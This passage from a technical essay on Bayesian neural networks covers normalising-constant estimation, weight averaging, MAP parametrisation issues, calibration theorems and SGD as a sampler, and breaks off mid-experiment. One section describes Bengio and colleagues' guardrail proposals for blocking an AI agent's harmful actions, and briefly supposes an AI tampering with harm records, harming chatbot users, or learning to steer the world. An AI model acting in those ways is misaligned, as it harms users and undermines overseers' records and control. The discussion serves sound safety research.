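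Sequential Monte Carlo moves a population of weight settings, called particles, along this path. At each step it reweights the particles, duplicates the good ones, discards the bad ones and moves all of them with a few steps of MCMC. *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the method can still require too much computation to be practical for large networks, partly because it uses the full training set for likelihoods and gradients. The paper studies schedules that bring in the data a batch at a time.

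Following the path can also give a wrong estimate. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (Yallup, 2026) tested it on an artificial distribution with a broad hump and a narrow spike that held 90% of the total probability. The spike's share is negligible for most of the path, then suddenly dominates. Sequential Monte Carlo missed the spike, and its estimates of the log normalising constant were about 2.3 nats too low, which matches counting only the remaining 10%.

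Nested sampling, an older alternative, raises a likelihood threshold and estimates how much prior probability remains above it. It handles sudden transitions, but the sharp threshold provides no gradient for gradient-based samplers to use, and general-purpose versions have been little used beyond roughly 100 dimensions. Yallup's method, Quenched Ensemble Sampling, softens the threshold so that the density falls smoothly to zero as a particle approaches it, and the resulting gradient steers particles towards higher likelihood. On the spike-and-hump test, its estimates were within about 0.2 nats of the exact constant in up to 500 dimensions.

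Yallup then applied both methods to classifiers with two hidden layers of 16 units and between 528 and 1,280 weights, on five small public data sets. For each data set he estimated the constant of a tanh network and of a ReLU network and took the logarithm of their ratio, so that a positive value favours tanh. He compared the results with those from a Laplace approximation around a MAP estimate.

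| Data set | Quenched Ensemble Sampling | Sequential Monte Carlo | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | −6.0 | −6.2 | +2.3 |
| Heart | +7.7 | +7.7 | +19.6 |
| Sonar | +5.3 | +5.2 | +15.7 |
| Australian credit | +10.5 | +10.6 | +36.9 |
| Red wine | −37.3 | −37.9 | +15.9 |

The two particle methods agree to within 0.6 nats everywhere. If they are right, the Laplace approximation gets the sign of the difference wrong on the glass and red wine data and exaggerates the difference on the other three datasets. There are no exact values to check them against, and the two particle methods could share an error because they use the same MCMC moves and the same number of particles. But they follow different paths, and the spike-and-hump test shows that they can disagree when one misses a region, so their agreement is good evidence that the estimates are accurate for networks of this size.

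The experiment also supports the point that the predictive average can be estimated without the constant. Yallup ran two ordinary MCMC methods, which do not estimate p(D), on the tanh networks. All four methods had test losses between 0.463 and 0.465 on the heart data, and their losses were nearly as close on the other data sets.

Pythia 31M has about 24,000 times as many weights as the largest of these classifiers. The number of gradient evaluations in Quenched Ensemble Sampling grew roughly as the number of dimensions to the power 1.2 on a simple Gaussian test. For a real network, each evaluation also takes more compute as the network and its training set grow. Yallup used 1,000 particles with 96 MCMC steps at every level. Accuracy may also suffer, since even on the Gaussian the estimates were already about 0.9 nats too low on average in 10,000 dimensions.

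## The case for averaging over weights instead of keeping the best setting

Neither training nor posterior sampling needs the normalising constant, so the argument for Bayesian averaging must rest on what the posterior contains besides its highest point. David MacKay and Radford Neal made this argument for neural networks in the 1990s, and Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov have made it for modern deep networks. They can point to four things the peak cannot supply: a measure of disagreement between weight settings that fit the data, a way to compare models, an answer that does not depend on the choice of coordinates, and a representative picture of where the probability lies. Since 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have used related reasoning to argue that an AI system should consider many hypotheses when judging whether an action is harmful.

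### Disagreement between weight settings that fit the data

Write q(y) for the posterior predictive distribution at a new image x. Its entropy, H[q] = −Σ q(y) log q(y), is the total uncertainty, and splitting it into the aleatoric and epistemic parts introduced earlier takes one step of algebra. Replace the q(y) outside the logarithm by the average of p(y | x, w) that it stands for, then add and subtract log p(y | x, w). The result is

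H[q] = average over w of H[p(· | x, w)] + average over w of KL(p(· | x, w) ‖ q)

The entropy term is the aleatoric part and the divergence term is the epistemic part. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only between identical distributions, so the epistemic part is zero exactly when all weight settings in the posterior make the same prediction.

Wilson describes ordinary training as a Bayesian approximation that replaces the posterior with an infinitely narrow spike at the MAP estimate. The average prediction q is then the MAP network's prediction, so the epistemic part of its uncertainty is zero at every input.

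A posterior with two equally probable weight settings shows what is lost by keeping only one. On one image, both settings give "cat" a probability of 0.5, perhaps because the picture is blurred. On another, one setting gives "cat" 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01.

| | Blurred image | Disputed image |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability of "cat" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total uncertainty (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
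| Aleatoric part | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.637 |
| Prediction from one setting | 0.5 | 0.99 or 0.01 |

Using the single setting loses nothing on the blurred image. On the disputed image, its prediction is nearly certain but has an even chance of being wrong. If the true labels follow one of the two settings and nobody knows which, the expected log loss there is 0.693 nats for the averaged prediction and 2.31 for the single setting. More generally, when the true setting is a draw from the posterior, the expected loss of any prediction r exceeds that of the averaged prediction q by KL(q ‖ r), so no prediction has a lower expected loss than q. This guarantee requires the prior and likelihood to be right, which is a strong assumption for a neural network.

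The epistemic part also equals the expected information gain about the weights from learning an image's label. The expected gain is 0.637 nats for the disputed image and zero for the blurred one. Adjusting a single network's confidence could make it output 0.5 for both images, but that output would give no reason to label one before the other.

Wilson argues that the data are consistent with many weight settings. He cites Timur Garipov and colleagues, who found large valleys in the loss surface where training loss stays very low but the networks make meaningfully different predictions on test data. He thinks ordinary training produces overconfident networks in large part because it ignores this disagreement, and he expects averaging over the weights to improve accuracy as well as calibration.

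Wilson also uses this argument to explain deep ensembles, which average several networks trained separately from different random starts. He regards them as a rough version of the Bayesian average that uses a handful of good weight settings instead of one, although many researchers had presented them as a rival to Bayesian methods. An ensemble helps only to the extent that its members compute different functions, because a second network that makes the same predictions adds almost nothing to the average. Wilson thinks ensembles outperformed some Bayesian approximations in a well-known comparison because those approximations spread their samples around a single peak. He adds that ensembles require several full training runs, and that methods built around one peak might perform better given the same compute.

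Unlike some other kinds of ensembling, Bayesian averaging is limited by its assumption that one weight setting is correct and that only a lack of data prevents us from finding it. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two available settings give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging them equally gives the correct probability of 0.5. But each toss multiplies the posterior odds between them by 9 or 1/9, and after 100 tosses the counts of heads and tails typically differ by about 10. The odds are then around three billion to one in favour of one setting, although both are wrong. Wilson acknowledges that averages can get worse with more data in such cases, but argues that large networks are flexible enough for one setting to be close to the truth, so converging on a single setting is usually desirable.

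### Comparing models and choosing the prior

We cannot tell which of two networks is the better model by comparing the heights of their posterior peaks, because those heights depend on the units used for the weights. A density over d weights is a probability per unit of d-dimensional volume, so measuring every weight in units ten times larger adds 2.3 nats per weight to the log density. The network with more weights gains more, although neither model has changed. Comparing training losses is no better, because a larger network can nearly always fit the training set more closely.

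The normalising constant p(D) can rank them, because it is a probability of the training labels and has the same meaning for every model. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (1991), MacKay explained why it does not simply favour the biggest network. When the posterior has one strong peak, the constant is approximately a product of two factors:

p(D) ≈ (likelihood at the peak) × (posterior width / prior width)

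The ratio of widths is called the Occam factor, after Occam's razor, the principle that one should not prefer a needlessly complex explanation. With several weights, it becomes a ratio of volumes. Its negative logarithm is roughly the amount of information the data supply about the weights.

Suppose the data narrow each weight to a twentieth of its prior range. Each weight then carries a penalty of 3.0 nats in log p(D), so ten extra weights carry a penalty of 30. A network with those ten extra weights has the higher p(D) only if its best fit makes the training labels more than 10¹³ times as probable as the smaller network's best fit does. But if the data do not constrain an extra weight at all, its posterior is as wide as its prior and it carries no penalty. The penalty therefore depends on how much the data narrow the weights, not just on how many weights there are.

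MacKay trained a hundred networks of varying complexity on one interpolation problem. The networks with the lowest training error did not have the lowest test error, but the estimated log p(D) tracked test error very closely. The match was much poorer when he forced all weights to decay at the same rate, an assumption that did not suit the problem. He treated such a mismatch as a useful sign of a problem with the model, and he admitted that no theory yet linked p(D) to performance on new data. Most networks today use a single decay rate, so the poorer match may be more relevant to them.

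The normalising constant p(D) can also be used to set the strength of weight decay. MacKay argued against using held-out data for this because it takes examples away from training and requires many training runs when there are several settings to choose. A full grid of ten values for each of five decay rates needs 100,000 runs, while the derivatives of log p(D) can be used to adjust all five rates during one run. MacKay credits the underlying framework to Stephen Gull and John Skilling in *Bayesian Interpolation*.

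It might seem simpler to maximise the posterior over the weights and the prior variance s² together. That fails completely. For d weights, the log prior is

log p(w | s) = −(d/2) log(2πs²) − |w|² / (2s²)

At w = 0 the second term is zero, and the first grows without limit as s shrinks. The likelihood there is poor but finite, so the joint density also grows without limit. Maximising it therefore leads to a network with all weights at zero, which ignores its input.

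A better fit to the data can offset only a little of the prior density gained by setting the weights w to zero and shrinking the prior scale s. With 50,000 images in ten classes, a network with zero weights gives every label a probability of 0.1, for a total log likelihood of about −115,000 nats. Giving every correct label a probability of 1 would raise this to zero. With a million weights, cutting s by 11% raises the log prior at w = 0 by more than that gain. A lower limit on s keeps the density finite, but the peak then moves to the limit, which is an arbitrary choice.

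Integrating over the weights before choosing s removes the problem. The integral p(D | s) is an average of likelihoods, so it cannot exceed 1 for class labels. As s goes to zero, the integral approaches the likelihood of the zero network, 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, and when s is very large, most of the prior falls on weights that fit the data badly. The best value of s lies between these extremes.

Another apparent solution is to integrate over s and then maximise over the weights. MacKay's *Hyperparameters* gives a small example in which this goes wrong. Four quantities have measured values of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The quantities come from a Gaussian with mean zero and an unknown standard deviation between 0.1 and 10. Integrating over the quantities to choose the Gaussian's standard deviation gives estimates of 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5, each ±0.9. Integrating over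 the Gaussian's standard deviation and then finding the peak gives nearly the same estimates.

Now suppose there are four more quantities that nobody has measured. They carry no information, so the first method's estimates do not change. The peak, however, moves to 0.040, −0.040, 0.035 and −0.035 for the measured quantities, with error bars of only 0.11, even though the measurements are about 3. This happens because the most probable value of each unmeasured quantity is zero, and counting four zeros as if they were observations makes the prior look narrow. A narrower prior pulls the measured values towards zero, which makes the prior look narrower still.

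A large network has the same ingredients, because the data determine some directions in weight space well and others hardly at all. MacKay's remedy is to count only the directions that the data determine. If the likelihood has curvature λₐ in direction a, the effective number of determined weights is

γ = Σ λₐ / (λₐ + 1/s²)

and the prior variance should satisfy s² = |w|²/γ. Each well-determined direction adds nearly 1 to γ and each undetermined one adds nearly 0.

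MacKay's method still maximises over s instead of averaging over it. He defends this by arguing that the data usually determine s well. The uncertainty in log(1/s²) is roughly √(2/γ), which is 0.1 when γ is 200. Replacing a distribution by its peak does little harm when the distribution is that narrow, but the posterior over a deep network's weights is broader.

### The peak moves with the choice of coordinates

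In the one-weight network, describing the same functions with different numbers can move the posterior's peak from one function to another. This can even change the prediction at the peak from uncertain to certain, while the averaged prediction stays the same.

Suppose a classifier ignores its input and gives every image the same probability θ of a positive label. The prior on θ is uniform, and both training examples are positive. The posterior density is 3θ², which is highest at θ = 1, so after two observations the MAP estimate gives a negative label zero probability.

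Most software would store the log-odds b instead, with θ = σ(b). To convert the density, multiply it by dθ/db = θ(1 − θ), which gives 3θ³(1 − θ). This is highest at θ = 0.75. A third coordinate that statisticians use, the complementary log-log, puts the peak at about 0.82. All three answers are exact peaks of the same posterior with the same prior, and the averaged prediction is 0.75 in every coordinate. (That it equals the log-odds peak is special to this model.)

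There is no limit to how far the peak can move. For a posterior over one weight, choose any positive function h(w) that is largest at a favourite setting w*. Define a new coordinate v whose slope is

dv/dw = p(w | D) / h(w)

Dividing p(w | D) by this slope gives the density over v, which is h(w), so the peak is now at w*. If h is constant, the density is flat and has no peak. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about models in general, that for any parameter setting, some description of the model puts the peak there.

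One response is to define the peak independently of the coordinates. Cerquides (2021), in *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors*, divides the density by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how quickly the predicted distribution changes with the parameters. For the two positive labels, this gives θ = 0.83 whichever coordinates are used, but the result is still a single setting and still differs from the average.

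Qiu and colleagues tried a similar correction on neural networks, looking for the most probable function instead of the most probable weights. Let g(x, w) be the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, and let M(w) be the average of g gᵀ over a chosen distribution of inputs. They maximise

log p(D | w) + log p(w) − ½ log det M(w)

The last term corrects for how the mapping from weights to functions stretches the space. Where small changes in the weights cause large changes in the function, the same probability spreads over a wider range of functions, so the density over functions is lower.

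On an artificial regression problem whose prior and noise level were known exactly, the corrected version found more probable functions and had lower test error than ordinary MAP training across a wide range of training set sizes. With few examples, ordinary MAP training fitted the noise and reached almost zero training error, while the corrected version's training error stayed near the true noise level of 0.1.

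For neural networks, the objective can be infinite whatever the data are, because the determinant of M(w) is zero wherever M(w) is singular. Qiu and colleagues prove that this happens wherever a symmetry of the network leaves the weights unchanged. For example, if two hidden units have identical weights, swapping them changes nothing. Raising one unit's outgoing weight and lowering the other's by the same amount then leaves the network's function unchanged, so M(w) is singular. Nearly every network has such points, and a perfect optimiser would end at one of them regardless of the training data.

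The method also requires choosing a distribution of inputs over which to average M, so its result depends on that distribution instead of on the weight coordinates. A poor choice raised test error in the artificial problem. When Qiu and colleagues assumed ten times too much noise, the correction outweighed the data and the model underfitted badly. The most probable function was also not always closer to the Bayesian average than the function with the most probable weights. In a model with two adjustable bumps, it was closer only when the prior was wide.

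A practical version of the method replaces the determinant with an easily computed penalty on how much the outputs change when random noise perturbs the weights. It had lower error than ordinary MAP training on seven of eight small regression data sets. For an image classifier adapted from one data set to another, it raised accuracy from 96.3% to 96.4% and lowered expected calibration error from 2.6% to 2.1%. Those gains are small, and the penalty might help for reasons unrelated to coordinates, since it favours solutions whose outputs change little when the weights change.

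Qiu and colleagues question how much the problem matters in practice. Nobody changes coordinates during training, and researchers developed today's architectures and training methods together with the standard coordinates. I think this point is right but limited. Because the most probable weights depend on the choice of coordinates, being most probable is not a reason to trust a network, though the network can work well for other reasons.

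Wilson argues that a vague prior makes the average independent of coordinates, because each weight setting then counts according to how well its function fits the data. That holds if one converts the prior to the new coordinates. A prior that is flat in θ is not flat in b, so choosing a new flat prior after changing coordinates changes the model and gives a different average.

### Almost none of the probability lies near the peak

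In a space with many dimensions, the point of highest density can be far from nearly all of the probability. MacKay illustrates this with a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions. 90% of its volume lies within 0.0023 of the surface, and less than one part in 10³⁰⁰ lies within 0.5 of the centre.

In a standard Gaussian over a million weights, the squared distance from the centre is the sum of a million squared weights, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum is close to a million, so the distance is close to 1,000, with a standard deviation of 0.7. More than 99.99% of the probability lies between 997 and 1,003. The density at the centre is e⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the density at radius 1,000, but there is so little volume near the centre that a random draw has about one chance in 10¹³⁸⁰⁰⁰ of landing within 500 of it. The same holds for any Gaussian posterior if distance in each direction is measured in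 standard deviations.

MacKay compares this to a physical system at a fixed temperature. At any temperature, the system's single most probable microscopic state is the one with the lowest energy. But a large warm system is almost never in that state, because vastly more states have higher energies.

An unrepresentative peak can still predict well. If the posterior is Gaussian and the output is linear in the weights, the output at the peak equals the average output, because the peak is also the mean. This equality can fail when the output is nonlinear. Suppose a model has a million weights with a standard Gaussian posterior, and it outputs the mean of their squares. The output is 0 at the peak, but its average over the posterior is exactly 1, and practically every draw gives an output within 0.01 of 1. Because the output barely varies between draws, this error is separate from the loss of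 epistemic uncertainty.

Real networks multiply weights from different layers, so they are nonlinear in this way, but the example is extreme and their posteriors are not standard Gaussians. MacKay also stresses that the distribution of low-dimensional quantities such as a prediction matters, while the density of a million-dimensional vector is of no interest in itself, and two very different densities can agree on those quantities. Deep ensembles also suggest caution. Each member is roughly at a peak of the posterior, so averaging their predictions includes the disagreement between functions that a single setting leaves out, but no member becomes typical of the posterior. If ensembles predict well, using typical weights may matter less than including that disagreement.

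### Keeping several hypotheses when the question is harm

The safety argument applies the same reasoning to theories about the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, consider two explanations that fit the data equally well, only one of which implies that a proposed action is harmful. A learner that puts all its belief in one explanation satisfies ordinary training objectives as well as one that divides its belief between them, so it may rate the action safe for no good reason. Averaging over both gives an intermediate probability of harm, and a cautious rule can then reject the action. They make the same case for ambiguous instructions, where committing to one reading could mean adopting a loophole.

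Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate the probabilities of answers to questions and have no goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

Averaging can still hide a high risk of harm that only a few theories predict. Suppose 100 theories are equally plausible, 99 predict no harm, and one predicts harm with probability 0.9. The average is 0.009, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 allows the action. If the posterior is right, 0.009 is the correct probability of harm. But a guarantee that holds whichever theory is true requires a stricter test. Because the true theory is unknown and the others may outweigh it in the average, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose using the highest probability of harm predicted by any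 theory that is still plausible.

For independent observations from a fixed source, the rule is to find the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. If the set of theories is countable and the true theory has a nonzero prior, the true theory has the highest posterior probability once there is enough data. The chosen theory's product is then at least as large as the true theory's, and its posterior probability is no larger, so it must predict at least as much harm as the true theory does. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed in advance.

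The observations an acting system collects are not independent, and the true theory may never dominate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues therefore use a weaker fact: with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one that holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in this set, and the highest harm estimate in the set is an upper bound on the true theory's estimate. The ranking and the cutoff compare posterior probabilities only with one another, so the normalising constant cancels.

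One test of the rules used a game with ten actions. A hidden string of ten binary digits determines the average reward of each action, and the game explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. There are only 1,024 possible strings, so the posterior can be computed exactly. At α = 1, the plausible set contains only the most probable theory, so the guardrail uses the MAP estimate alone. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked an action and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost everything and the agent earned little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain posterior average.

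The experiment supports keeping more than one theory, but it does not show that the pessimistic bound beats the average. For a uniform prior over 1,024 strings, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence only if α is below 0.00005, which is at the overcautious end of its range. Small risks also accumulate, even when the estimates are perfect. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, a 25-step game has about a 93% chance of ending in one.

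Bengio and colleagues also describe a case in which more data cannot help a learner choose between two theories. One predicts when harm occurs, and the other predicts when someone records that harm occurred. As long as the recording works, both make identical predictions, so their relative probabilities never change. A MAP estimate would keep whichever had the higher prior. A set with a small enough α keeps both, so a guardrail could block a first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

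### A predictor trained towards the posterior

Nobody can list every theory about the world, so the practical proposal is to train a neural network to output the averaged prediction directly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most developed version. Its predictor takes a question in natural language and estimates the Bayesian posterior probability of the answer. The training data distinguish established facts from claims, so a false statement on a website is recorded as the fact that somebody made that statement. The training objective is zero only when the predictor matches the posterior on every question.

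The predictor's weights still come from an optimiser that minimises this objective. The average is over theories about the world, and a network with a single setting of weights can approximate it. For example, the network can learn to output 0.5 where two theories disagree. But many weight settings may do about equally well on the training questions and give different answers to new ones, so the original problem recurs. Bengio and colleagues accept that after finite training the predictor will answer some questions overconfidently. They prove only that such answers become rare if the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it receives in use.

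Proponents of averaging over weights have a partial answer to concerns about approximation error. The prior and the data determine the correct posterior probability, so the remaining error comes from limited computation and more training can reduce it. Until that error is small, they recommend wide safety margins and abstention. The 2025 proposal acknowledged that researchers had tried the relevant inference methods only on specialised theories with short descriptions.

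Their safety theorem concerns the imperfect predictors that training produces along the way. Call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of some specified harm beyond an accepted limit. Group predictors into bands of similar training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at random initialisation, and let C be the largest factor by which training raises that fraction within a band. Then

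probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The inequality follows almost immediately from the definitions, so everything depends on whether C and R are small.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments per user at which the guardrail has to misjudge the risk. If each error had an independent probability of 0.01, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10 to the power −20,000. This is an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Independence is doubtful because a network reuses the same weights for every user. A single learned error about what counts as harm could cause all 10,000 misjudgements, and if one predictor in a thousand within some band had that error, R would be at least 0.001.

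R is also difficult to measure. A randomly initialised network almost never has low loss, as the estimate for Pythia 31M showed, so one cannot sample the important bands by drawing random networks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that R and C cannot be computed directly, and that a search for dangerous predictors can refute a claim that R is small but cannot prove it.

For a small C, they rely on how the predictor learns. A system trained to predict accurately might learn to make the world more predictable, or to steer it in other ways. Their design forbids any training signal that depends on the effects of the predictor's answers. The data set is fixed, and later observations can enter only a future training run. This removes the direct incentive to steer but does not rule out an accidental one, so they list limited accidental enrichment as an assumption.

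A related objection is that a network could hold beliefs that its answers do not reveal. The predictor is designed to reason through explicit statements and assign each a probability, so inconsistent steps in an argument raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem, because some internal representations may be impossible to put into words.

Even an exact posterior might not be safe. The data may contain too little information about a hazard, the prior may be bad, or many individually acceptable answers may add up to a large risk. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so it does not cover hazards that the posterior misses. It also leaves out deliberate misuse and the behaviour of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

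## The case that one well-trained network is enough

The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose is a single network with one setting of the weights, trained until its outputs match the right probabilities. Some theorists think that ordinary training already does something similar for ordinary classifiers, and that calibration comes from the loss function and enough data, without averaging over weights. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give a careful version of this argument in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*. They find it encouraging because it suggests that networks can have accurate uncertainties without priors or the extra computation that Bayesian methods need.

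### Why a low loss can imply calibration

A proper loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error, has its lowest expected value when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. A network that minimised such a loss over all possible functions would therefore output the true probability for every input, and so be calibrated. But real training searches only the functions that one architecture can compute, and it usually doesn't find the best of them.

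Calibration can then fail even in a very simple model. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, half the examples are negative, with x uniform between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x uniform between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the true probability of a positive label is 0.5, and outside that range the label is certain. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve to this data. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy predicts a probability of about 0.79 at x = 0.9, although only half the examples there are positive. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher.

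Błasiok and colleagues therefore looked for a weaker condition than the lowest possible loss. Suppose we adjust a trained predictor by applying a fixed function to its outputs, for example by turning every 0.9 into 0.8. The adjustment depends only on the output and ignores the image. If 90% of the inputs with output 0.9 are positive, then 0.9 is already the best single number for them, and no adjustment can lower the expected loss. If only 80% are positive, changing 0.9 to 0.8 lowers it. So a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its outputs lowers the loss. (The loss has to be strictly proper, meaning that the true probability is its only minimum.)

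Real networks are at best nearly calibrated, so the argument needs a measure of how far off they are. The usual measure, expected calibration error, can jump when the outputs barely change. Suppose a predictor outputs 0.499 for every negative example and 0.501 for every positive example, with equal numbers of each. All the examples with output 0.501 are positive, so the calibration error is 0.499 if we don't group nearby outputs together. If we move every output by 0.001, to 0.5, the error drops to zero.

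The smooth calibration error avoids this problem. For labels y equal to 0 or 1 and a predictor f, it is

smCE(f) = max over η of E[(y − f(x)) η(f(x))]

where E is the average over the data distribution. The function η takes values between −1 and 1, and it is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its value never changes by more than its input does. The best η is high where the predictions are too low and low where they are too high. Because it cannot treat 0.499 and 0.501 very differently, the predictor above has a smooth calibration error of only about 0.0005.

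The post-processing gap, pGap(f), is the largest reduction in expected squared error that one can get by changing each output v to v + η(v), where η is again 1-Lipschitz and the result stays between 0 and 1. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

smCE(f)² ≤ pGap(f) ≤ 2 smCE(f)

The proof expands a square. Adjusting the outputs by η reduces the squared error by

2 E[(y − f(x)) η(f(x))] − E[η(f(x))²]

The first term is at most 2 smCE(f) and the second can only make the reduction smaller, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, take the η that attains the smooth calibration error, write β for that error, and adjust the outputs by βη instead. The reduction is then 2β² − β² E[η²], which is at least β² because η never exceeds 1 in size. (If an adjusted output falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearest end only lowers the error.)

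An overconfident classifier might output 0.9 for half of the images and 0.1 for the other half, when the true frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2. Correcting the outputs lowers the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16, a gap of 0.01. The inequality then guarantees a smooth calibration error of at most 0.1, and the actual value is 0.04.

Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, for which the same definitions do not work. If the true frequencies are 0.1 and 0.9 and the outputs approach 0 and 1, the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05 while the possible reduction in cross-entropy grows without limit. Błasiok and colleagues solve this by adjusting the log-odds instead of the probabilities, by at most 4 in either direction. The smooth calibration error is then at most the square root of half the gap, where the gap is the most that such an adjustment could lower the cross-entropy. If the gap is at most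 0.005 nats, the error is at most 0.05.

### From the theorem to deep networks

The theorem does not show that trained networks have a small gap, but Błasiok and colleagues give an informal reason to expect one. A few extra layers could compute any simple adjustment of the outputs. If such an adjustment lowered the loss noticeably, further training would probably find it, or the people building the network would add a layer and train again. Logistic regression lacks this flexibility because its log-odds must be linear in the inputs.

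This reasoning applies to the loss on new data, whereas training lowers the loss on the training set. A network that has memorised its training images can give every correct training label a probability of 0.999, so adjusting its probabilities would barely lower the training loss. If it is equally confident on new images but right about only 95% of them, it is overconfident. Błasiok and colleagues use this gap between training loss and loss on new data to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers, trained to fit small data sets perfectly, had poor calibration. Current models train on much larger data sets, sometimes in a single pass, so their two losses are close. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's log-odds by one number fitted to held-out data, is a practical adjustment of the same kind.

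The argument also holds only if the loss is a proper scoring rule throughout training. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) found that maximum-likelihood fine-tuning improved calibration in language models, while reinforcement learning made their confidence less reliable.

### A theorem for training with a squared penalty

MAP estimation under a Gaussian prior adds a squared penalty to the loss. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, analyse training of this form on a finite data set. They minimise

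L(f) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

over a class of functions whose norm ‖f‖ is at most 1. The optimisation error is the amount by which L(f) exceeds its lowest value in the class. If the class is closed under adjustment, meaning that adjusting the outputs of any function in it gives another function in it, then

smCE on the training set ≤ √(λ + optimisation error)

To see why, suppose some adjustment lowers the average squared error by g. The adjusted function is still in the class, so its penalty is at most λ and its objective is at most L(f) − g + λ. The minimum of the objective is L(f) minus the optimisation error, so g is at most λ plus the optimisation error. The earlier inequality then gives the square root.

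With λ = 0.0001 and perfect optimisation, the bound is 0.01. An optimisation error of 0.01 raises it to about 0.1, so the bound is informative only if training gets very close to the minimum.

The closure condition is hard to satisfy. Fujisawa and Futami examined kernel methods, which build a function from weighted similarities to the training examples. For the Laplace kernel, where similarity decays exponentially with distance, the condition holds only when the input is a single number. For the Gaussian kernel, it fails however many numbers the input contains. The one-dimensional Laplace case is still useful for correcting the outputs of an existing classifier, since each output is a single number.

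Without closure, they prove a weaker bound for a broad family of kernels. For a kernel with a maximum value of 1 and the best choice of λ, the bound guarantees a smooth calibration error of 0.1 only with nearly three billion training examples. Their experiments did much better than this, so the bound is loose.

Even in the favourable case, the bound for new data does not go to zero under MAP estimation with a fixed Gaussian prior. This bound has an extra term proportional to 1/√(nλ), which measures how much the fitted function can depend on the particular training set. With a fixed prior, λ falls as 1/n, so nλ stays constant and the term never shrinks. For the whole bound to go to zero, λ has to fall more slowly than 1/n.

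The theorems cover only binary labels, and they do not apply to deep networks trained with weight decay. The penalty in the theorems is on a norm of the whole function, while weight decay penalises the squared weights. Neither Fujisawa and Futami nor Błasiok and colleagues prove that a deep network meets the conditions. A predictor can also have a small calibration error without being useful. When Fujisawa and Futami made λ very large in kernel logistic regression, the predictor output the overall frequency of positive labels for every input, which is almost perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish one input from another.

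### Gradient descent as an approximate sampler

A single network is also easier to defend if SGD tends to reach functions in proportion to their posterior probability. The trained network is then more like a random draw from the posterior than like its peak. This would greatly weaken two objections to using the peak, that it depends on the choice of coordinates and that it can be far from most of the probability.

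Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when SGD samples from the posterior near a single optimum. With a constant learning rate, the weights first move towards the optimum and then keep bouncing around it, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Consider one direction in which the average loss has curvature a and the gradients of individual examples have variance b². With learning rate ε and batches of S examples,

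variance of the weights under SGD = εb² / (2Sa)

variance under the posterior = 1 / (na)

The two are equal if ε = 2S/(nb²). This condition depends on the gradient noise but not on the curvature, so a single learning rate can match the posterior in every direction only if the noise is the same in every direction. Suppose the noise variance is 1 in one direction and 100 in another. The learning rate that Mandt and colleagues recommend as the best compromise then makes the variance of the SGD iterates about 50 times too small in the first direction and twice too large in the second.

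In their analysis, multiplying each step by the inverse of the full noise covariance matrix makes the match exact, but for a million weights that matrix has 10¹² entries. They also assume that the steps are small, that the noise is Gaussian and constant near the optimum, and that the loss is a quadratic bowl. This last assumption is doubtful for networks whose likelihood is flat in many directions. Their method keeps the learning rate constant, but practitioners usually lower it during training. The weights then bounce around less and less and, in the classical theory, converge to a local optimum. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), Smith and Le similarly found that SGD samples from a version of the posterior if its noise is constant and equal in all directions.

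SGD could still arrive at each function about as often as its posterior probability implies, even if it gets the distribution around each optimum wrong. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by training a two-hidden-layer network a million times to separate odd digits from even ones. Every run used the same 10,000 images, started from new random weights and stopped once the network classified every training image correctly. They recorded the labels each network gave to the same 100 test images, and treated each distinct list of labels as a function. They estimated the posterior probabilities with a Gaussian process, which describes random networks as their layers become infinitely wide.

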